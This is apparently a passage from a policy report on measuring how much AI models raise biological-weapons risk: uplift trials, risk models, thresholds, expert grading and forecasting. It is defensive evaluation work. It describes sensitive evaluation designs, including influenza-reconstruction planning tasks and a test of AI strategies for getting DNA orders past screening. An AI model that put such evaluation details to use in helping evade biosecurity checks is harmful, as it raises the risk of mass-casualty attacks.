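Anthropic had said that a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk. Ho and Berg pointed out that the internet-only baseline was 25%, so the threshold would be a score of 125%. If scores stop at 100%, nobody could reach it, because even perfect plans would score only 4 times the baseline. The system card didn't give the range of possible scores, so the scale may go above 100%.

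If the control group scored 25%, a ratio of 2.5 means the Opus 4 group averaged about 63%. Since scores can't exceed 100%, this is a gain of half the maximum possible.

The same ratio can also describe very different changes:

| Score without AI | Score with AI | Ratio | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 2 | 5 |
| 45% | 90% | 2 | 45 |
| 1% | 5% | 5 | 4 |
| 12% | 60% | 5 | 48 |
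| 25% | 100% | 4 | 75 |
| 0% | 10% | Infinite | 10 |

If 1,000 people attempt a task, doubling the success rate from 5% to 10% adds 50 successes, while doubling it from 45% to 90% adds 450. A threshold set at a fivefold increase would flag a rise from 1% to 5% but miss one from 25% to 100%. A threshold in percentage points avoids this problem, though it can miss a small gain that matters because the harm is so severe.

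The ratio also depends on who is in the control group. If the assisted group scores 60%, a control group that scores 12% gives a ratio of 5, while one that scores 25% gives 2.4. A developer could stay below the threshold by recruiting people who are better at searching the internet.

Anthropic's percentages are scores for a plan, so they don't measure how many people would succeed. The Stack's *Claude 4 of blackmail bioweapons and bad code* reports that experts who probed Opus 4 saw substantially more risk in parts of the acquisition pathway, but also found critical errors that would have stopped many attackers.

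With only 8 to 10 people in each group, chance can greatly affect the measured gain. If each group had ten people and individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, a measured gain of 37.5 points would have a 95% confidence interval of about 19 to 56 points. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend recruiting enough people for a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would be a safety concern. They also want developers who claim that a model is safe to show that its effect lies within limits set in advance. A result that isn't statistically significant, such as Sonnet 4's 1.7, doesn't show this.

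Later trials tested a different task, reconstructing a virus. The ratio was 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 1.82 for Opus 4. Vaccaro and colleagues found no published sample size for these trials, so it is unclear whether the difference is meaningful. The tasks and marking also differed from those for acquisition plans, so the ratio of 1.97 does not show that Opus 4.5 was less dangerous than Opus 4, which had a ratio of 2.5 on those plans.

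Anthropic released Opus 4.5 under the same safety level as Opus 4 and judged that the model hadn't crossed the next threshold for weapons. A blog post, *Claude Opus 4.5 system card* (2025), reports that the company defined the next safety level partly by a model's ability to raise a second-tier state weapons programme to the standard of a first-tier one. What uplift ratio on a virus-reconstruction task would correspond to that ability is unclear.

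### From a test result to the risk of an attack

An uplift ratio doesn't show how much more likely an attack has become. Anthropic said in its Claude 4 system card that it was unsure how measured uplift translates into real-world uplift, and that its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model.

Luca Righetti of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, has published a model of this kind. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, considers attacks in which one to five people, acting on their own, cause an epidemic that kills more than 10,000. The model multiplies six numbers:

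A × L × O × R × E × D = expected deaths per year

- A is the number of people with the relevant education and enough money to try.
- L is the share of them who could make a known virus in a laboratory.
- O is the share of those who would also overcome real-world obstacles, such as avoiding detection.
- R is the share who would try in a given year.
- E is the chance that an attack causes an epidemic.
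- D is the number of deaths if it does.

Righetti then asks what would change if AI systems produced two test results. In one randomised trial, AI would raise by 10 percentage points the share of people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering who can make an influenza virus within three months. In another, graduates using AI would write attack plans that a panel of security experts rates as satisfactory.

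The table shows Righetti's central estimates before and after these results. The last row multiplies the four rows above it.

| Input | Laboratory biology PhDs | Science and engineering bachelors | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (A) | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make the virus (L) | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Would overcome real-world obstacles (O) | 67% | 26% | 26% |
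| Would try each year, per million (R) | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per year | 0.006 → 0.012 | 0.002 → 0.034 | 0.001 → 0.010 |

Righetti's tables label O as the share who would be caught or stopped, but the calculation uses it as the share who get through.

In total, attacks rise from about 0.008 a year to 0.057. Righetti puts the chance that an attack causes an epidemic at 20%, so the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from about 0.16% to 1.1%. Righetti's simulations, which draw each input from a range, give a similar rise, from 0.15% to 1.05%. The 90% range for the 1.05% figure is 0.15% to almost 13%. Eleven reviewers who had seen a draft of the reasoning gave somewhat lower estimates.

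The published death toll rises from 2,000 a year to 14,000, but 14,000 is probably too low even on Righetti's assumptions. Righetti assumes that an epidemic would kill 2.5 million people on average, and 1.05% of that is about 26,000. The published figures seem to be medians of the simulations. A few extremely deadly epidemics pull the average well above the median, and the average is the better guide to how much harm to expect.

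### What moves the estimate

Only about a third of the increase in epidemic risk comes directly from the laboratory result. If the success rate for people with bachelor's degrees increases from 1% to 11% and nothing else changes, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 0.47%. The rest comes from assuming that the same AI would also help PhDs and everyone else, and that more people without PhDs would try once success became easier.

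The rating of the attack plans doesn't change any number in the table. Righetti assumes that the extra people who succeed in the laboratory are less able than those who would have succeeded anyway, and that better help with planning roughly makes up for this. On this model, a planning trial like Anthropic's would be of little use for estimating risk without a laboratory result.

R, the share of people who would try, is one of the least certain inputs. Righetti estimated it partly by comparing it with other rare violence, such as recorded attempts to assassinate US presidents. The estimate for people with bachelor's degrees could be ten times too high or too low.

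This uncertainty makes the cut-off equally uncertain. Suppose a developer will accept at most 0.1 percentage points of extra epidemic risk a year from people with bachelor's degrees. With R at 0.03 per million, the developer could accept AI raising their laboratory success rate by up to 3.2 percentage points. That limit falls to 0.32 points if R is ten times higher and rises to 32 points if R is ten times lower. Better laboratory trials can't narrow this range, because it depends on how many people want to cause an epidemic. Governments may have private information that would help narrow it.

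The length of a trial also matters, because a gain of 10 points after three months is more worrying than the same gain after two years. Righetti estimates that about a third of would-be attackers who put in a month of work would continue for three months, and only 8% for a year. Most people with bachelor's degrees who could succeed today would need at least a year, so AI would add many more successes if it cut the work to three to six months.

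The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues is also more informative when judged against Righetti's 10-point level than when judged by its ratio. The trial couldn't rule out a doubling of the completion rate, but the 95% interval for the difference between the groups runs from about -10 to +7 percentage points, which excludes a 10-point gain. This result applies to mid-2025 models used over eight weeks on tasks easier than making influenza from start to finish.

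### When tests stop ruling danger out

A low score can rule out danger even when a high score doesn't establish it, so developers can set two cut-offs and treat scores between them as uncertain. Outside partners helped Anthropic set a lower and an upper bound for six computational biology tasks in the Claude 4 tests. All the models scored clearly below the lower bound on four of the six tasks.

Opus 4's result in the acquisition trial fell in the uncertain range. Its ratio of 2.5 was half of Anthropic's stated level of concern, but the company still released the model under AI Safety Level 3, which has stronger security measures and protections against misuse. Anthropic called this decision "precautionary and provisional". It released Sonnet 4 at the same time under the weaker Level 2.

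OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse websites and operate a computer. OpenAI treated the product as having reached its "High" level for biology and turned on the matching safeguards, although it said it had no definitive evidence that the product could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

Developers can also respond to a high score by dropping the test. One of Anthropic's tests for AI research skills asked models to remove near-duplicate entries from a file. If fewer than 20% of attempts succeeded, the company considered a certain level of engineering skill ruled out. Opus 4 succeeded in 33% of attempts and Sonnet 4 in 28%, so Anthropic declared the test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out that level of skill.

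This was defensible, because passing one small programming task doesn't show that a model can automate research. Anthropic also had harder tests that the models still failed. But if a developer drops every test that its models pass, it may eventually have none left that it could use to rule out the danger. It would then have to apply the safeguards anyway or find another argument for safety.

### How Anthropic judges the higher threshold

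Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers significant help for people with basic technical backgrounds who want to make known weapons. CB-2 covers novel weapons.

Righetti's model gives a reason to treat novel weapons separately. If AI also helped attackers find a new virus, the yearly chance of an epidemic would rise only from 1.05% to 1.3%, but the published estimate of deaths would rise from 14,000 to 52,000, mainly because the virus could be much deadlier.

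*RSP Evaluations*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, describes the model as likely to have crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic assessed under version 3.0 of its safety policy, which puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk. In July 2026 Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5. Anthropic treats the newer Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities and gave it the same protections as Opus 5.

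The CB-1 decision no longer depends much on a precise score, since Anthropic applies the safeguards anyway. CB-2 is harder to judge. *Claude Fable 5*, a copy of the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, calls the finding that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also says that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

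Anthropic has also changed the wording of CB-2. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* records that the threshold previously covered models that could help moderately resourced teams with expert backing. It now requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet. A model that made an expert team twice as fast might fit the old description without being able to replace a world-leading specialist.

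*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, describes how Anthropic decided that this later model was below CB-2. The company relied mostly on experts and non-experts who worked with the model and judged that it lacked strategic judgement and expert-level ideas, and did not give well-calibrated technical advice. Fewer than ten experts may have taken part, and only three assessed its help with chemical weapons. The reviewers agreed that the model was probably below the threshold, but thought the same amount of evidence would not be enough for stronger models.

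The reviewers also questioned the human baseline in an automated test of RNA design. Human participants had two to three hours, which would cost $300 to $750 at the specialist pay the reviewers quoted. The model had two hours of tool use and a million tokens, priced at about $50. The reviewers estimated that people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. If the model would do better with a larger budget, the comparison overstates how far it falls below the specialists. Anthropic could check this by plotting the model's score against the computing it uses.

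### The costs of false alarms and misses

A developer will restrict harmless models if it sets the cut-off too low, and release a dangerous model without enough protection if it sets the cut-off too high. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a dangerous model is worse than a false alarm, so researchers should reverse their usual priorities and tolerate more false alarms. For example, they advise against strict statistical corrections for testing several outcomes, because these can hide a real danger.

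How many false alarms to tolerate depends on the costs. Let p be the probability that a model is dangerous, M the yearly harm if it is dangerous and unprotected, e the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, and C the yearly cost of the safeguards, including legitimate research they block. Safeguards are worth their cost when:

p > C / (e × M)

Righetti estimates the extra harm in the scenario with both test results at about $100 billion a year. If safeguards cost $2 billion a year and prevent half of that harm, a developer should use them whenever the probability of danger is above 4%. Both safeguard figures are invented for illustration, but under them a developer that can't rule out the danger has reason enough to act, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2025. Righetti's estimates of the harm range from $10 billion to $1 trillion a year, however, and the required probability is 40%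 at the low end and 0.4% at the high end.

More drastic measures need stronger evidence. If withholding the model cost $45 billion a year and prevented 90% of the harm, the probability that the model is dangerous would have to be above 50% for withholding it to be better than releasing it without safeguards. The same test result can therefore be strong enough to justify filtering biology questions but too weak to justify cancelling the release.

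A developer also loses less from a precaution it can reverse. Anthropic could relax its filters if better evidence showed that a model wasn't dangerous. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't add protections later, so it should act on a lower probability of danger.

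## What domain experts contribute and how reliable they are

Almost every number in a decision about safeguards depends on judgement. People have to estimate the probability that a model is dangerous, the harm it could do and the share of that harm that safeguards would prevent, because nobody can measure these directly. Biologists and security specialists also choose the tasks, write the questions and mark the answers, so their mistakes can enter the evidence before anyone calculates a risk.

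### Six jobs for different kinds of expert

Subject-matter experts know very different things. A virologist knows how cultures fail. A weapons analyst knows what past groups and state programmes tried, and where they got stuck. Someone who teaches practical classes knows which mistakes beginners make and how long they keep making them.

| Job | Knowledge it needs most | Who is likely to have it |
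|---|---|---|
| Choosing the steps that matter | What has stopped real attackers | Weapons and terrorism analysts, some with access to classified material |
| Writing and checking questions | Current laboratory practice in a narrow specialty | Working virologists and molecular biologists |
| Supplying baselines | The ordinary skill of a defined group | A representative sample of that group |
| Grading open answers | Which errors would ruin an experiment | People who have done the procedure and seen it fail |
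| Probing a model freely | The subject, and how to get good work out of a model | Specialists who use AI a lot |
| Forecasting real-world effect | Beginners' progress, attackers' behaviour and how often such things happen | Probably nobody has all of it |

Specialists are probably most reliable when they write questions, because they can draw on their own work and other specialists can check the answers. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, 57 virologists helped develop the Virology Capabilities Test.

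When experts serve as a human baseline, the choice of people matters more than what any one of them knows. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o4-mini scored 45.1% on BioLP-Bench, a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, compared with 38.4% for human experts. It suggests that this could be a "concerning threshold crossing". But the experts needed only a bachelor's degree in a relevant field and hands-on laboratory experience, so a first-year doctoral student could have qualified. The result therefore provides little evidence about whether o4-mini was better than a senior virologist.

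A test that draws on rare knowledge from many specialties has a different problem, because any single expert will score low. On World-Class Biology, a SecureBio test of advanced research problems, biologists with PhD-level training averaged below 14%, while Reflection's Beam model scored 37.9%. A state weapons programme would have a team that could divide up the questions and score higher than any of its members.

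Open-ended probing of a model requires both knowledge of the subject and skill at using AI. A virologist who rarely uses chatbots may underestimate what the model can do, while one who uses them well may overestimate how much it would help a beginner, who doesn't know which questions to ask or which answers to reject.

### Marking plans that nobody tried

The small planning trial in Reflection's Beam report is a useful example of expert grading because the report describes who built the marking scheme and how it worked. Reflection asked 20 people from outside science and engineering, none educated beyond undergraduate level, to plan a laboratory reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus. Scientists have already reconstructed that virus and published the work, so the task tested help with a known threat and required no new research.

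A company called Nemesys Insights built the rubric, or marking scheme, with its own experts and two outside specialists in influenza. They identified 14 indicators, which are areas that a written protocol should cover if it is to succeed in a laboratory. A plan passes or fails each indicator, and the experts gave more weight to the ones they considered more important. The final score combines the weighted indicators with how far the plan gets through the stages in order:

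score = 0.8 × indicator score + 0.2 × progress score

Suppose for simplicity that all 14 indicators have equal weight. A plan that gets the first seven right and the rest wrong would score 50 out of 100. A plan that fails the first one but gets the last seven right would score 40, because it makes no progress in sequence. If a successful protocol needs all 14, neither plan would work, and even a plan with 13 could score above 90 and still fail. The score is therefore closer to a measure of how complete a protocol is than to a probability of success.

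Most participants assembled almost nothing. Nine of the ten people using Beam and eight of the ten using Kimi K3 scored zero. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but one person using Kimi K3 scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi K3 average would have been about 1.1.

Influenza specialists chose the rubric's indicators, which is some evidence of the scores' content validity. If they chose well, a plan that fails nearly all the indicators would almost certainly fail in a laboratory too, so the zeros are believable as assessments of the plans. The zeros are less informative about the models, because a person who learned a great deal but passed no indicator gets the same score as one who learned nothing.

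A high score would be harder to trust than a low one, because the designers left several key indicators out of the rubric. This was a sensible precaution, since a complete rubric would have been an information hazard, but it means a plan could get full marks and still lack something essential.

Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory, so the study has no evidence that the scores predict laboratory results. The experts may be right about which errors are fatal, but the scores can't confirm it. For example, a careful technician might notice and correct one error at once, while another might go unnoticed and ruin weeks of work. A rubric that fails a plan on the same indicator for either error treats them as equally serious.

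Researchers could test this kind of rubric with a harmless virus. They would write a parallel rubric for that virus, have novices write plans for producing it, and ask trained laboratory staff to follow each plan exactly. If plans with high scores usually produced the virus and plans with low scores usually didn't, that would be some evidence that rubrics built this way predict laboratory results. Using the influenza rubric would still require assuming that the method works equally well for a more dangerous virus.

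The graders had less to judge in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. To pass the cell culture task, a participant had to maintain human cells through three consecutive transfers to fresh dishes, with more than 85% of the cells alive. Experts still had to choose that standard, but passing then depended largely on a measurement.

Rubrics also depend on which strategies their writers thought of. Reflection used three AI models to mark a test of getting DNA sequences past the checks on orders, with a rubric that covered certain strategies. Beam's answers often used other strategies and got little or no credit. Those answers may well have been useless, since Reflection found that they relied on nobody trying to rebuild the original sequence. But a workable, unanticipated strategy could have scored just as badly, and a dangerous model might be good at finding such strategies.

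### When two experts agree on 80 plans out of 100

A single specialist marked all the plans in the Beam trial, so nobody can calculate how closely a second specialist would have agreed. Even with two markers, agreement figures can mislead, especially if most plans are bad.

Take an invented example in which two experts each read 100 plans, and each calls 20 of them viable:

| | Expert B: viable | Expert B: not viable |
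|---|---|---|
| Expert A: viable | 10 | 10 |
| Expert A: not viable | 10 | 70 |

Two experts agree on 80 of 100 plans, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because 70 of those 80 are plans that both rejected. They agreed on only 10 of the 30 plans that at least one of them called viable. An expert who rejected every plan without reading it would also agree with either of them on 80 plans.

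Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would happen by chance. If pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, then:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Two people who each call 20% of plans viable at random would both say "viable" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) and both say "not viable" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so they would agree 68% of the time by chance. If the observed agreement is 80%, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

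The same 80% agreement can give very different values of kappa. If each expert had called half of the plans viable, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.6. If each had called only ten viable, agreement on 80 of the 100 plans would mean they never called the same plan viable, and kappa would be about −0.11. A report should therefore publish the whole table, or at least how many plans each grader called viable.

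Random grading errors also make AI look less helpful than it is. Suppose 10% of plans are viable without AI and 20% with it, so the uplift ratio is 2. A grader who passes 80% of viable plans and 10% of nonviable ones would pass 17% of the plans written without AI and 24% of those written with it. The measured ratio would be only about 1.4.

Planning studies that find no effect need cautious interpretation. Peppin and colleagues describe a RAND study in which 45 participants worked in groups to plan a biological attack, some with the internet and a language model and others with the internet alone. Plans from the groups with the model did not score significantly higher. The model may have added little, but noisy marking and a small number of groups would make this result more likely even if the model had helped.

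A high kappa doesn't show that the experts are right. Two virologists who trained in the same laboratory might agree on every plan because they share the same mistaken belief. Adding graders reduces random error, but only results from outside the group can reveal an error they all share.

### What experts predicted for the laboratory trial

The Hong trial gave researchers an unusual chance to check experts' predictions against an outcome. Before the results were in, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts, usually on geopolitical questions) to predict them. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues compared these predictions with the share of novices who completed all three core tasks.

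| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI | Ratio of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between the virologists' and the superforecasters'. The trial's organizers had made a similar mistake when they planned it.

The trial result is uncertain because so few people finished. Five completions out of 76 are compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 15%, and four out of 77 with about 2% to 13%. The superforecasters' 8% for the internet group was therefore about as accurate as could be expected, and the overall median of 12% was reasonable. The virologists' 30% was clearly too high. Every group of forecasters, including the superforecasters, overestimated the completion rate for the AI group.

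The virologists came closest on the ratio of the completion rates with and without AI. Their medians imply that AI would raise the rate by about a third, while the superforecasters' medians imply that AI would double it. This comparison is only suggestive, because dividing one median by another isn't the same as asking each person for a ratio. But it fits the idea that the virologists' main error was misjudging beginners. Cell culture and cloning are routine for them, and they may have forgotten how hard the work is without a supervisor. People who teach practical classes to first-year students might have done better, but the survey didn't include them as a separate group.

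Parry and colleagues warn that the differences between groups are noisy, and none of their significance tests found a clear difference. When they repeatedly resampled the forecasters, the superforecasters had the lowest medians and the virologists the highest in more than 75% of the samples. They also ranked all the forecasters by accuracy on 12 questions about the trial. The top 15 included ten superforecasters, five biosecurity experts and no virologists. If accuracy were unrelated to group, the chance of having no virologists in the top 15 would be only about 1.5%. This comparison is post hoc, but it is consistent with the pattern in the medians.

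Trial participants' impressions of how useful AI would be were also unreliable. Over the weeks, participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those with AI lost confidence in it. An expert who has never watched a beginner use a chatbot during lab work may be as optimistic about AI as the participants who went without it.

METR's post on the trial says that experts had disagreed widely about how well novices would do, and that the result gave them a baseline. It also calls the recorded predictions a very useful reference point.

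### Dates that were wrong within months

*Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, July 2025) reports an earlier FRI survey on AI and biological risk. FRI asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters how likely people were to cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028. It then asked how that chance would change if AI systems achieved certain results.

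Of the experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 59% reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity alone and 17% in laboratory work alone. This was a better mix than most evaluations have, and 78% of the experts had a doctorate.

| Scenario | Median expert's annual risk |
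|---|---|
| No condition | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza | 1.25% |
| The same, with protections against misuse of AI models and compulsory screening of DNA orders | 0.4% |

Most survey participants thought that AI wouldn't match the best team of virologists until after 2030. When FRI and SecureBio tested this with five teams, OpenAI's o3 already matched the best one, as of April 2025. FRI thinks AI has probably also reached a second level in the survey, strong performance on long written questions about making biological weapons. The superforecasters were no better than the experts here, so their success with the laboratory trial doesn't make them a safe replacement for the experts.

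Within about a year, experts greatly underestimated how soon AI would do well on a written virology test and overestimated how much AI would help novices in a laboratory. Both errors would follow from believing that answering troubleshooting questions is nearly as hard as troubleshooting in the laboratory. Someone who believes this will expect AI to take years to answer the questions, and will expect a model that can answer them to be a great help.

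The estimate of 1.5% also looks doubtful now that o3 has met its condition by matching the virologists. If people had believed the estimate, their forecasts should have risen after that result. FRI surveyed forecasters about the laboratory trial after publishing the o3 result, and their median risk for 2028 was still 0.3%. This was a different group, and some of them may not have known o3's score, but their forecasts show no sign of the fivefold rise that the first group had predicted.

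One explanation is that respondents answered a broader question than they were asked. They expected AI to match top virologists only after 2030, so when they imagined it happening by early 2026, they may have pictured AI that was far more capable in general. But o3 achieved the score without those broader advances. A developer who set a danger threshold at this score because experts associated it with a fivefold rise in risk would have trusted the estimate too much.

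Estimates about laboratory results were more consistent between the surveys. Forecasters in the later survey put the risk at 1.3% if half of the novices in a trial completed the core tasks, close to the earlier survey's 1.25% if half of non-experts made influenza. This agreement is some reassurance that people weren't picking numbers at random, though both groups could still be wrong. Forecasters may find it easier to reason from what people can make than from a test score.

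### Rounds of private revision

Experts who meet and talk tend to follow the most senior or most confident person. The Delphi method, which researchers at RAND developed in the 1950s, avoids this by keeping participants anonymous to each other. Each person gives an estimate with reasons, a facilitator shares a summary of the responses, and everyone revises their estimate in private. The rounds usually end when the estimates stop changing.

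When experts in a Delphi study revise their answers after seeing each other's, the answers normally converge, but not necessarily on the truth. FRI's follow-up to its survey on the laboratory trial worked a little like a Delphi round. Three months after the first survey, 65 of the 77 forecasters saw the trial results and each other's forecasts and answered again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the risk of a large outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and the spread narrowed considerably.

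Some of that narrowing was reasonable, because the trial was new evidence. But people also tend to anchor on a number they have just seen. The forecasters predicted that 7% of the AI group would succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and half of them gave figures between 6% and 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. They agreed this closely even though the rate they had just seen came from older models and was based on four completions.

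Discussion alone seems to produce less agreement. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes an earlier tournament with about 170 people, roughly half superforecasters and half domain experts. They made forecasts alone, revised them after discussion in groups of their own kind, and revised them again after joining a group of the other kind. Superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially about biological catastrophes. The essay nonetheless treats their forecasts as the best available estimates, which may be fair given how few alternatives there are.

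Bridget Williams and FRI explain that the organisers kept the most sensitive question, about catastrophic risks from engineered pathogens, out of the main tournament because of information hazards, and instead asked about it in a separate survey at the beginning and end. Structured discussion relies on participants sharing their reasons, but on the most dangerous subjects, a good reason may be something they shouldn't share.

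The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) involves more conversation. Each expert first investigates the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies in that range. For instance, an expert might estimate that 2% to 30% of novices would finish, with a best guess of 10% and 80% confidence in the range.

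The group then compares the anonymous answers and discusses why they differ. This often reveals that people understood the question differently. For example, one expert may have been thinking of a single task and another of the whole series. Everyone then makes a second private estimate, and the facilitator combines these mathematically. The experts don't have to agree, so a virologist who still thinks 30% would finish can keep that estimate, and the final spread shows the remaining disagreement.

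### Weighting experts by their record

Delphi and IDEA usually give every expert the same weight. Roger Cooke's classical model gives more weight to experts who do well on seed questions, whose answers the organisers know but the experts don't. For each seed question, experts give a low value that they think has a 5% chance of being too high, a middle value that they think is equally likely to be too high or too low, and a high value that they think has a 5% chance of being too low. For a well-calibrated expert, about 5% of the true answers should fall below the low value, 45% between the low and middle values, 45% between the middle and high values, and 5% above the high value.

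Let N be the number of seed questions, pᵢ those four expected shares and sᵢ the shares that actually occurred. The calibration score C is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance:

C = P(χ² ≥ 2N Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ))

Here χ² follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is standard for comparing observed shares with expected ones. The table shows the result for 20 seed questions, assuming that the answers outside the range fall half above it and half below.

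| True answers inside the expert's 90% range | Calibration score |
|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 1 |
| 16 of 20 | 0.62 |
| 14 of 20 | 0.10 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.0001 |

Cooke's method multiplies each expert's calibration score by an information score, which is higher for experts who give narrower ranges, and gives no weight to anyone whose calibration falls below a cut-off. Experts therefore can't do well by giving very wide ranges, but narrow ranges don't make up for being wrong too often. Someone whose 90% ranges contain the truth only half the time gets almost no weight, however senior they are.

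The method needs questions that resemble the real one, and for a harm that has hardly ever occurred, nobody has a supply of past cases to ask about. Organisers could use questions about related matters:

- how many beginners complete a harmless laboratory workflow in a given time;
- how often trained staff fail when they follow a published protocol;
- how long past state weapons programmes took over a particular stage, where records are available;
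- how well the next AI model will do on a test that already exists.

Seed questions are proxies too. An expert who predicts cell culture results well might be poor at predicting how many people want to cause an epidemic. Giving separate questions to separate panels, each with its own seed questions, would address this. Righetti's risk model already divides the problem into parts, so virologists could estimate success in the laboratory, teachers could estimate how beginners progress, and terrorism analysts could estimate how many people would try.

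FRI's 12 scored questions about the laboratory trial illustrate how seed questions might work in practice. Before the results came out, the 15 most accurate forecasters gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for all forecasters, so relying only on them would have lowered the estimate by less than half. After learning the results, they lowered their median to 0.10%.

Relying only on the most accurate forecasters would also have left most of the disagreement in place. Among all 77 forecasters, the middle half of the estimates of the danger ran from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200. Among the most accurate 15, it ran from 0.01% to 0.725%, a factor of more than 70. These 15 best understood what novices could do in a laboratory but still disagreed widely about the danger, presumably because most of it depends on things the trial didn't measure.

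### Whether to trust them

In *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making for public policy*, the risk analyst M. Granger Morgan (2014) argued that careful elicitation can be valuable but has firm limits. One limit is that a subject can have many experts but none whose knowledge supports a prediction. This may be true of predicting how many people would try to cause an epidemic. Terrorism analysts know a great deal about past attacks, but so few of those were serious biological attacks that their knowledge may not support an estimate of the rate.

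Morgan also warned against words such as "likely", because experts attach very different numbers to them, and against averaging the views of people who disagree about how the world works. Suppose half of a panel thinks physical skill stops nearly all novices and puts the risk at 0.01%, while the other half thinks it doesn't and puts the risk at 1%. Nobody on the panel believes the average of about 0.5%, and it hides that they disagree about one question, which an experiment could help answer. The average is still a sensible figure for a decision that can't wait, if both views are equally plausible.

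Morgan also argues that elicitation shouldn't replace research just to save money. The laboratory trial illustrates this, because a survey could have produced a figure for novice success in a few weeks, but that figure would have been wrong.

Nobody has a workable substitute for domain experts, though. Superforecasters did better than virologists at predicting the trial's results, but they couldn't have designed its tasks or judged whether a stand-in organism fails in the same ways as a dangerous one. Writing the questions for Meta's private biology tests required outside experts who knew which laboratory workflows matter to an attack. Some of the relevant facts are also classified, so only people with security clearance can compare a test with what governments know about real programmes.

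If a cleared expert says that a test covers the wrong step but can't explain why, nobody else can check the claim. Organisers can ask a second cleared expert the same question without revealing the first one's answer. If both pick the same step, the developer has better grounds for changing the test and still doesn't need to learn the secret.

Two experts who agree may share a blind spot, however, and the field is small. Three of the ten members of Active Site's advisory board for the laboratory trial are among the people Righetti thanks for discussions of the bioterrorism model. Righetti was also a senior author of the trial and co-wrote the 2025 survey. This overlap isn't improper and is probably hard to avoid. But a judgement that appears in a trial, a survey and a risk model may have come from one set of conversations, so a developer shouldn't count it as three pieces of evidence. Adding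 people from neighbouring fields, such as industrial cell culture or science teaching, would do more to expose a shared mistake than another biosecurity specialist would.

Developers also decide which experts to hire. A company that wants to release a model could favour people who tend to find it harmless, perhaps without intending to. The Beam rubric carries a related risk, because the client can change the relative weight of individual indicators and progress through the sequence. Developers can reduce both risks by fixing the weights and the criteria for choosing experts before anyone sees a result. Whether outsiders should choose the experts is partly a question about independent review.

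Experts can also be confidently wrong, as the virologists were about novices. Virologists are still worth consulting, because their error concerned a question outside their daily work. They are much more reliable when explaining why a particular culture failed. Someone forecasting how a thousand strangers would behave with a chatbot needs different knowledge and should have a record on similar questions.

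The easiest way to build that record is to collect forecasts before every new trial. Forecasters have already predicted that 7% of novices with AI would complete the core tasks in a 2026 repeat of the laboratory trial, and 11% in 2030. If 25% completed them in a repeat with current models, forecasters would have underestimated AI again, as they did with the virology test. By their own estimates, the yearly risk of a large outbreak would then be about 0.7%.

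## Reporting and independent review

Outsiders can judge an evaluation only by what the developer shows them. If a company reports only that its model scored 45% on a virology test, below the company's threshold for concern, readers don't know what the questions were like, how virologists would have scored, how hard the evaluators tried to get good answers from the model, or why the company chose that threshold.

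### What a reader needs to see

In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. They revised it after feedback from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. The standard's 28 criteria include most of what a reader needs to judge a proxy task.

| What the developer reports | What a reader can then check |
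|---|---|
| The actor, the harm and the skill that the test measures | Whether the test covers something that stops this actor today |
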